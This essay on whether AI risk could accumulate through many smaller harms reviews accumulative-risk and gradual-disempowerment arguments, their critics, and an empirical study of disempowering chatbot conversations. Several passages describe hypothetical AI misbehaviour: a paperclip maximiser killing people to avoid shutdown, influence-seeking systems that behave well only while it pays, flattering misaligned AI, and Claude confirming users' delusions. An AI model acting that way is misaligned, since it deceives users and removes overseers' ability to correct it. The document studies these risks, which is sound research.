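# What gradually accumulating AI risk would mean for long-term AI safety research

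## What does it mean for AI risk to accumulate?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. The long-term part of the field deals with harms from which humanity would never recover. For most of its history it has centred on one scenario, in which someone builds a machine far more capable than any person, and the machine pursues goals its makers did not intend and takes control before anyone can stop it. Other writers have described a slower route, in which AI could ruin humanity's prospects through many lesser harms, none of them fatal alone, that add up over years or decades. If they are right, safety researchers may be giving too much attention to the takeover scenario and almost none to several other dangers.

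### Existential catastrophe and the single event

Both accounts concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a loss of humanity's potential from which it cannot recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its early form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. It kept the word "existential" for outcomes that wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

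Some outcomes that people survive count as existential catastrophes because the loss is about as great as in extinction. Greaves (2023) gives examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Toby Ord takes the same view in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that humanity could lose its long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

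Speed is not part of these definitions. But Ord also wrote that by a catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", which he called "the point where we failed", rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the remark as typical of how the field has thought about AI.

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human intelligence) whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to use their bodies as raw material. The story is supported by the ideas that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, are useful for very different goals. Because the story involves a single AI and a single moment of failure,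 a researcher who accepts it knows to examine that AI before anyone runs it.

Ord's remark allows a milder reading. "Decisive" can mean abrupt, but it can also mean that the outcome is fixed from then on. If farms pollute a lake for thirty years, there is some year after which the fish will not come back, and a historian could fairly call that year decisive even if nobody noticed anything at the time. Such a point is usually called a threshold, past which a system no longer returns to its earlier state without exceptional effort. Since Ord rules out combinations of events, Kasirzadeh has grounds for reading him the stricter way. Both sides can still agree that there is a point of no return, but they differ about how humanity might reach it.

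### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently cripple it. Decisive risk is the risk of a single event of this kind, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with what people want).

Accumulative risk is the risk of existential catastrophe through many smaller harms that compound over time. According to the accumulative hypothesis, these harms gradually weaken a society's resilience, which is its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would survive triggers the catastrophe. The harms come from many ordinary AI systems rather than one extraordinary one, and each system disrupts only part of society. Kasirzadeh compares the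 process to greenhouse gas emissions, which look trivial individually but together change the climate. She draws the path as a zigzag with partial recoveries, so a good year would be weak evidence that the overall trend had turned.

She has in mind familiar harms, including manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers usually classify these as AI ethics problems and treat existential risk as a separate subject with separate experts. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is true, this division is misplaced, because at least some of the harms that worry Gebru are early stages of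 what Hinton fears, although Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms from AI have no existential implications.

### Two shapes of slow risk

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a year after Kasirzadeh's paper, drew wide attention to a different way that slow catastrophe could end. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well in part because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the public loses much of its leverage. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. It requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no plot by AI systems, since firms, officials and individuals following their own incentives are enough to drive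 it.

Life could feel pleasant while AI risk accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" version in which people keep or increase their wealth while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all economic activity serves AI operations. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean. In a harsher "absolute" version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

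The absolute version would count as an existential catastrophe by anyone's definition if it became permanent. The relative version is more contentious. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. Calling this loss "existential" will not persuade someone who thinks a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost little, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

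People often conflate Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis with Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. This is understandable, since both describe slow processes involving many AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also list Kasirzadeh's hypothesis among their related work and write of "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", so accumulative risk in the broad sense covers both. But in Kasirzadeh's account, society grows fragile until a triggering event makes it collapse, and everyone alive at the time would know that something terrible had happened. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence without a trigger or visible collapse, and national income may rise throughout.

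It is even hard to say when the second kind of catastrophe would take place. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value that the future actually loses. She leans instead, without claiming a conclusive argument, towards defining it by the loss of *expected* value, meaning the value that it is reasonable to expect given the evidence. On this definition, the catastrophe could be complete once recovery has become very unlikely, long before anyone suffers from it.

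Fragility and disempowerment call for different research. Researchers studying fragility would ask which systems depend on which others, how close they are to a threshold, and what would help them recover from a shock. Researchers studying disempowerment would ask who is actually making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other quantities, AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Progress on one problem may not help with the other, and could make it worse. For example, a government could automate its power grid, police and emergency services so well that blackouts become rare and short. A researcher who measured only resilience would report a success, even though citizens would have less say than before because the government no longer needed their cooperation.

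### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper already included existential risks that unfold slowly. He sorted existential risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but never reaches its potential), "shrieks" (an advanced future arrives, but only a narrow and poor version of it) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared). A badly programmed superintelligence was one of his examples of a bang. Bostrom thought that a whimper might take a long time to play out but could still matter for policy now, because near-term choices may decide whether humanity starts down that path at all. The idea of gradual disempowerment descends from the whimper, but it is set in the coming decades rather than a remote "posthuman" age. Kasirzadeh's collapse is closer to a crunch, which Bostrom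 judged much less likely than a bang.

Sixteen years later three legal scholars objected to the whole habit of looking for the killer event. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness within human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A major earthquake is a hazard, but it endangers a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse. The formula is more useful for sorting causes than for calculating risk, but because it multiplies the three factors, it does show that risk grows with vulnerability even when the hazard stays constant. Liu and colleagues argued that researchers had focused on hazards big enough to kill everyone unaided.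 They wrote that such a hazard is sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary, because a badly weakened society could succumb to a much smaller one. They called the slow routes to catastrophe "boring apocalypses" and pointed out that past civilisations had often declined slowly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made a similar complaint in AI policy. At the time, analysts divided AI risk into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which technology changes the situation that people act in. They give the example of European railways in 1914. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, rail timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and so helped to bring on the First World War, although the trains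 ran as intended and nobody misused them. In structural cases, correcting one careless engineer or one malicious user does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) appeared a month later and is the version AI safety researchers know best. Christiano thought failure probably wouldn't be a sudden takeover by one powerful AI, and described it in two parts. In the first, AI makes people very good at reaching goals they can measure, and the measures slowly diverge from what people wanted. For instance, police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. Human reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes, and people may never reach a point where they agree that things have gone wrong. Six years later, Kulveit and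 colleagues named this gradual loss of influence, which needs no triggering event, "gradual disempowerment".

In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only as long as it benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures in automated systems that society can no longer do without. This resembles Kasirzadeh's triggering event, but a large difference is that powerful AI systems with their own aims remain afterwards, and people cannot get rid of them. A slow build-up can therefore end in something close to the takeover described in the older picture. Christiano also conceded that he would expect something closer to that older picture if AI improved fast enough, because AI would have little time to spread through society first. The main objection to the accumulative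 account stems from this concession.

### Risk factors and full pathways

Much of the argument about slow risk depends on distinguishing risk factors from full pathways, which its advocates do not always do. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without itself being one, much as high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke. A full pathway is a chain of causes leading from present conditions to an outcome with no recovery. It is much easier to show that AI creates a risk factor than to show that it opens a full pathway.

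One example from Liu and colleagues is clearly a risk factor. Unemployment from automation, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda might leave the public so distrustful, and governments so unwilling to cooperate, that countries could not deal with an engineered pathogen. The pathogen would cause the deaths, and AI would have made them harder to prevent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a nuclear example of the same type. If AI made it possible to track a rival's hidden missiles and submarines, each side in a crisis would feel pressure to strike first, and a war might follow in which no AI system took part.

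A little arithmetic shows what separates the two claims. For the version with a triggering event, the chance of catastrophe is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(shock) × P(no recovery, given the shock)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a very severe shock this century is 10%, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from it 1% of the time. The risk is then one in a thousand. If AI harms weaken society until the second figure is 5%, the risk rises to five in a thousand. This fivefold increase matters a great deal, but the harms have acted only as a risk factor, because the catastrophe still requires a rare, very severe shock. For a full pathway, the harms must weaken society so much that a modest shock, of the kind that happens every few years, would cause a catastrophe. Bostrom would have called most of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list endurable, so anyone arguing for a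 full pathway must explain how endurable harms add up to one that nobody can recover from. The formula of a shock followed by a failed recovery does not fit gradual disempowerment, which involves no shock. Anyone arguing for that pathway must instead show that people who had lost their influence could not regain it.

Even the weaker claim would justify changing some research. Kasirzadeh allows that her hypothesis can be read as describing accumulated harm that is catastrophic but not existential, and a risk factor that multiplies other dangers deserves attention even if it could not destroy humanity on its own. It is harder to say how much attention, because the candidate research directions differ widely. Some researchers would work on early warning, meaning information that a threshold is near, received while people can still act on it. Its value depends on lead time, the time between the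 warning and the point at which action no longer helps. Others would work on resilience, or on adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For example, a bank adapts when it stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity because anyone can now clone a voice.

All of this would draw on the same limited supply of people and money as the work on keeping a single powerful system under control, and the existence of accumulative risk does not eliminate decisive risk. The practical question is therefore which research becomes more valuable if risk accumulates, and which becomes less valuable.

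## How could many smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Anyone who claims that AI opens a full pathway to existential catastrophe, and not merely a risk factor for one, has to explain every step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. For instance, proof that chatbots spread false claims would not show whether a distrustful country could restart its power stations. Kasirzadeh has set out the steps of a pathway that ends in collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues have set out the steps of one in which people lose their influence while everything keeps running. Both pathways have weak links, though in different places.

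### How a small failure spreads

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, which researchers have also applied to financial shocks and climate tipping points. In her account, a catastrophe starts with a disturbance that may be quite small, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads to whatever depends on that model, then grows, either because other systems build on the mistaken output or because the effects loop back and strengthen the original fault. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

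Suppose many insurers use an AI model that underestimates flood risk in one region. They price policies too low, so banks lend freely there and builders put up more houses. The new houses enter the model's data as a sign that the region is safe, so insurers lower their prices further. For years nothing seems wrong. Then one wet winter bankrupts the insurers and several of the banks, although the region had survived wetter winters before.

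Most disturbances fade, as when engineers fix a bug or regulators close a loophole. Kasirzadeh's account therefore also assumes that as damage builds up across society, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disturbance becomes more likely to make matters worse. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe the same pattern in a city taken over by organised crime. The gangs intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, so each crime makes the next one harder to punish. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risk works somewhat like this, but admit that they have no tight argument for it.

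Harm can also accumulate on a much smaller scale, in one person's conversations with a chatbot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) lists four ways this might happen: repetition, the order of interactions, lasting effects, and feedback between user and system. Because no single conversation has to break a rule, the harm could build up unnoticed. But a population of slightly misled people would still be a much smaller harm than the collapse of civilisation.

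### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", to show how smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants help to run homes, businesses and cities. Deepfakes have polluted public information so badly that people can hardly hold a rational political debate. Criminals hijack smart fridges and mirrors and link them into networks, called botnets, to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who have learned to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world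 economy has split into a Western and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have set groups against one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

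Kasirzadeh supports some of these links with evidence and assumes others:

| Link in the scenario | Support for it |
|---|---|
| AI makes surveillance, deception and attacks easier | Argued, with real cases such as the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece |
| The harms reach their 2040 levels | Assumed; Kasirzadeh stipulates the figures for jobs and wealth |
| Harms in different areas worsen one another | Partly argued, from general features of connected systems |
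| Attackers can black out three continents at once | Assumed |
| Blackouts spread into finance, health care and communications | Argued by analogy with real cascades, such as the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe |
| Distrust blocks a joint response, and conflicts become wars | Assumed |
| Civilisation never recovers | Barely argued |

Even the links that are backed by an argument have weaker support than they seem to. Kasirzadeh cites a network model by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in which two networks that depend on each other fail more easily than either would alone. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the model but point out that applying it to real infrastructure takes evidence about actual dependencies and safeguards. A hospital with its own generator, for example, can keep its power when the grid fails. But safeguards that look separate may fail together. If the generator's fuel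 supplier takes orders over a mobile network that needs mains power, the hospital can't order more fuel during a blackout, and the generator will stop when its fuel runs out after a few days.

The trigger also fits the hypothesis badly. Accumulated harms are supposed to leave society so fragile that a modest shock is enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in any society with electricity. Kasirzadeh does not consider the same attack on a world without the background harms, so it is unclear what those harms contribute.

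Long chains are also improbable. If each of five links had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. This does not refute the accumulative hypothesis, since many other chains could lead to the same end. But it does mean that MISTER is useful as a list of links to investigate, and that its vividness is not evidence.

### The same shocks, a weaker society

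Setting the story aside, a short calculation shows how much a loss of resilience could matter by itself. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that society suffers one shock a year, and that the sizes of the shocks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Small shocks are then common, and each extra unit of size makes a shock about 2.7 times rarer. The chance that a given year's shock is larger than some level R is

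P(shock > R) = e^(−R)

Let R be society's tolerance, the largest shock it can survive. If R stays at 7, the chance of failure in any one year is e^(−7), or about 0.09%. The chance of at least one failure in 30 years is

1 − (1 − e^(−7))^30 ≈ 2.7%

Now let accumulating harms reduce R by 0.1 each year, so that it is 6.9 in year 1 and 4.0 in year 30. The shocks are exactly as before. To find the risk, multiply together the chances of surviving each year and subtract the product from 1:

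1 − (1 − e^(−6.9)) × (1 − e^(−6.8)) × … × (1 − e^(−4.0)) ≈ 16.8%

| Year | Tolerance R | Chance of failure that year | Chance of failure so far | So far, had R stayed at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.25% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.67% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.83% | 16.8% | 2.7% |

The total risk is about six times higher, and the danger comes late. By year 30, the annual risk is twenty times what it was at the start. Yet after 20 years of steady decline, the society has a 94% chance of having survived, so withstanding two decades of shocks is poor evidence that its tolerance has not fallen.

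The example assumes that tolerance falls and does not show that AI would cause this. AI could also raise tolerance, for example by speeding up vaccine development or the repair of software flaws. A single number R is a crude way to represent a complicated society, and real shocks do not arrive once a year from a fixed distribution. AI might well make the shocks themselves larger, as it does in MISTER. Most importantly, "failure" in the calculation means that society breaks down, which is not yet an existential catastrophe.

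### Do collapsed societies recover?

Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses of civilisations without losing its future, and asks why the next collapse should be different.

She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly become global. COVID-19, for example, began as an outbreak in one place and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good point, because ancient civilisations that fell usually had surviving neighbours who preserved crafts, crops and writing, and a global collapse might leave none.

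But Kasirzadeh's reply addresses how far a collapse would spread, while the objection was about whether it would last. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her because the world economy was growing again within about a year. The connections that spread harm can also carry help. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in widely scattered places and in different circumstances, so some forms of adaptation may remain possible even after an unprecedented disaster. They also argue that failing to recover by some date, even after a long dark age, would not show that recovery was impossible. In their view, anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

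Their accounting extends the formula of a shock followed by a failed recovery, so that it also covers losses without any disaster:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given the disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

Suppose, again with an invented number, that one breakdown in a hundred is permanent. The 16.8% risk from the falling-tolerance example then becomes an existential risk of about 0.17%, compared with 0.03% in the society whose tolerance did not fall. The sixfold ratio remains, but the absolute size of the risk depends heavily on the share of breakdowns that are permanent, which Kasirzadeh hardly discusses.

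In Kasirzadeh's view, the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently the weaker of the two. But at least one difference counts against it. In the takeover scenario, the superintelligence remains afterwards, with both the motive and the means to stop people from regaining control. After the collapse in MISTER, nothing comparable prevents recovery. An advocate of the collapse route could propose an obstacle that would, such as engineered pathogens that keep circulating, a tyranny that takes power after the collapse, or the influence-seeking AI systems in the second half of Christiano's story. Each of these would need its own defence. As it stands, the argument supports the claim that accumulating harms are a serious risk factor and could cause a global catastrophe, but it leaves open whether that catastrophe would be existential.

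### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Gradual disempowerment is the kind of existential catastrophe in which the loss is permanent but no disaster occurs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people would lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture once these no longer depended on them.

In the economy, that leverage may decline unevenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how firms combine people and machines. In the model, companies with mixed workforces gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if each company employs either only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can make the machine companies cheaper and drive the human ones out of business all at once. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly for years and then jump, even if AI improves steadily.

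David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. This reading of history is contestable, since ideas and organised movements also won people their rights, but the argument can work even if the reading is only partly true. Rulers who want to crush a protest have always had to worry about whether the police would obey. They would have less reason to worry if AI systems collected the revenue, staffed the offices and patrolled the streets.

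Culture is the least familiar of the three. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, but so far, communities whose ideas stopped them from feeding or defending themselves have tended to disappear, along with those ideas. When AI does the feeding and defending, a harmful ideology no longer destroys the community that holds it. Tom Davidson, a critic of the theory, considers this one of its best points in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. AI systems would also produce much of what people read, watch and talk to, and would increasingly produce it for one another.

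### When a remedy moves the problem

People who lose influence in one of these areas can normally use the others to regain it. Workers whose wages are falling can vote for a party that promises to raise them, and consumers can boycott a company whose lobbying they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken people's influence in all three areas at about the same time. Money pays for lobbying and media, laws affect which businesses are profitable, and beliefs shape what voters and shoppers ask for, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others.

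Taxation shows how solving an economic problem can create a political one. Suppose that AI companies take over most of the work, and the government taxes them and pays every citizen a generous income. This succeeds as economic policy, because nobody is poor. But a government that mistreated its workers used to risk its own revenue, and now that revenue comes from a few companies. Citizens' income therefore depends on their political influence just when the government has less reason to listen to them.

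Something similar has happened in rentier states, which live on income from natural resources instead of taxes on their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, compares a future state funded by AI capital to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public jobs and generous subsidies. These two countries suggest that a state that does not need its citizens' taxes may still keep them comfortable while giving them little say in how it rules. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

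Norway is evidence to the contrary, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades, if they are strong before the money arrives. Supporters of the AI tax similarly want governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to do so.

Researchers disagree about where the cycle begins. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture. Distorted values lead to bad politics, then to weak regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. Davidson thinks the economy comes first. He argues that as long as people have far more money than AI systems do, their demand will determine which culture thrives, and people who let AI exploit them will visibly do so badly that few others will imitate them. If he is right, protecting people's wealth would also protect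 much of their culture and politics. If *Memetic Capture* is right about the order, people who are rich but manipulated might still spend and vote their influence away.

There is little evidence to decide between them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a cycle in which institutions neglect long-term work, lose their expertise and hand more decisions to AI. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard remedies. But Sahoo built the cycle and its point of no return into the equations, so the results follow from those assumptions and are not independent evidence for them.

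The premise about lost expertise is still plausible. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which would take people who still know how to do the work. A tax office that dismissed its last human assessors ten years ago may have the legal right to switch off its AI system but no practical way to do so. On this point the case for gradual disempowerment is stronger than the case for collapse, because the process that causes the loss also removes the means of reversing it. Even so, the loss is not permanent, because people can retrain, given time and money, unless someone with power prevents them.

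### Everyone, or almost everyone?

Davidson accepts much of this but doubts the conclusion. He questions how owners would lose control of AI systems that do what they want. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. The dozens of people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and they would have strong reason to coordinate before they all lost power. Davidson expects extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe that stems from misaligned AI. He guesses that technically aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than either.

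His argument is strong against the claim that *all* humans would lose influence, but weaker against the claim that the 99.9% who own no AI company would. Permanent rule by a few hundred people might be an existential catastrophe, in line with Ord's "permanent dystopia", and the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce it without a coup. Davidson grants this, and calls it a different and interesting route to concentrated power. The research question then becomes who owns and commands the AI systems.

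Davidson also tries to build the best case for the opposing view. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, in a world where slightly misaligned AI gives its users an advantage. Users prefer flattering systems to truthful ones. They adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that the distant future does not matter, or that an AI that wants to make paperclips is entitled to the resources. People who see the danger use less AI and so control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. However, the scenario requires moderate misalignment to persist for years, and he suspects that this is unstable because people would set millions of capable AI systems to work on fixing it.

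Finally, Davidson asks why society could not deal with these problems as they appear, when it will understand them better and have more powerful AI to help. The obvious answer is a spiral of the kind Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt describe, in which the first thing society loses is its ability to respond. Whether that happens depends on how people react as conditions worsen.

### Conflict, resistance and correction

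In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues are badly incomplete, because they describe feedback that reinforces the damage and leave out feedback that would hold it back. In both accounts, societies slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition, but history suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

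Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Predictions about AI could have the opposite effect, frightening people into preventing the predicted outcome. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of transformative AI, possibly before such AI exists. Responses would also vary from place to place. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. Jedlička therefore doubts that one path would lead the whole world to the same end.

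Jedlička overstates his criticism when he writes that the feedback in these scenarios is "exclusively" reinforcing. Kasirzadeh's path includes partial recoveries, and in a footnote she raises the problem of detecting when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, although their resistance only leads the government to watch them more closely. Jedlička himself notes that both accounts mention governance levers. But neither account explains why corrections would keep failing, and everything else depends on that premise.

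A forecast that leaves out correction can be wrong by a factor of four even if it describes the harms correctly. In the falling-tolerance example, R fell by 0.1 a year for 30 years, and the risk was 16.8%. If people notice after ten years and stop the decline, R stays at 6.0 and the 30-year risk is about 6.4%. If they also repair the damage as fast as it occurred, R is back at 7 by year 20 and the risk is about 4.0%, not far above the 2.7% for a society that never declined.

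Resistance does not always lead to correction. Jedlička thinks that some of it could be violent, and he describes a possible conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who want to restrict it. In Kasirzadeh's terms, such a conflict would be one more harm, or even the triggering event. Jedlička also concedes that a government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. His critique makes a steady, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it also makes a collapse through conflict somewhat easier to imagine.

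The argument about lost leverage holds up best. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. The Luddites, English workers who broke machines, had little lasting effect even though the economy of their day could not run without workers. Jedlička replies that AI threatens skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than weavers were, and this may well be true as long as firms still need some of them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, professionals will eventually lose that advantage, so protest would be most effective early, when the harms are still mild and fewer people see a reason to protest.

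A region that adopted AI slowly could preserve skills and institutions that others had lost and help them recover, which weakens the case for a permanent global collapse. But if keeping people in charge weakened its economy or army, it would have to hold out against rivals that had not done so. Jedlička does not claim that it would succeed. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and he warns against survivorship bias, since no one would be left to learn from a world that had failed to correct itself.

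## Is there evidence that harms from AI are compounding?

Harms from AI compound when one harm makes the next more likely or worse, rather than only adding to the total. Both slow routes to catastrophe depend on compounding. Countries live with many unrelated harms, such as road deaths and burglaries, for decades without coming closer to collapse.

### Telling compounding from growth

A rising total of AI harms is poor evidence that they are compounding. If people have twice as many conversations with chatbots and the same share go badly, the harm doubles even though no bad conversation caused another. Two harms can also rise together because something else causes both, as when a recession increases both fraud and distrust of government.

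Harm A makes harm B likelier if, among people or organisations that are otherwise alike,

P(B | A) > P(B | no A)

Two harms compound if together they do more damage than the sum of what each does alone. Suppose a computer failure makes a hospital cancel operations for two days if its staff can work on paper, and for ten days if they have forgotten how. Forgetting causes no cancellations while the computers run, so eight of the ten days come from compounding.

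To show either effect, researchers would need to follow the same people or organisations over time, record both harms and the order in which they occurred, and compare this group with a similar one that did not experience the first harm. A randomised experiment is best, because a hospital that neglects its paper routines has probably neglected other things too, and those could also cause the second harm.

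The strength of the effect matters as well. Let g be the average number of further harms that each harm sets off. If g is below 1, then 100 initial harms eventually become

100 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 100 / (1 − g)

If 100 initial harms each cause an average of g further harms, and those cause more at the same rate, the total is 125 when g is 0.2 and 1,000 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until people intervene or there is nothing left to damage. Epidemiologists reason similarly about how many people each patient infects. A study could therefore prove that harms compound even if the danger is small, and every repair by society lowers g. Most research on AI harms measures either a total or one step in a chain, so any value of g for society as a whole is a guess.

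### Distorted beliefs, one conversation at a time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Kulveit's co-author Duvenaud also contributed to the paper. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. This is much narrower than gradual disempowerment, because someone whose job and vote no longer had any influence could still see the world accurately and act on their values.

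A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation has reality distortion potential if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, and action distortion potential if the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard, since grading a moderate conversation as severe would still count as within one level.

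Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates that include moderate cases vary a great deal by subject:

| Subject of conversation | Share with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
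| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all use, so the overall average understates how common the problem is in personal conversations. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely go back to say so.

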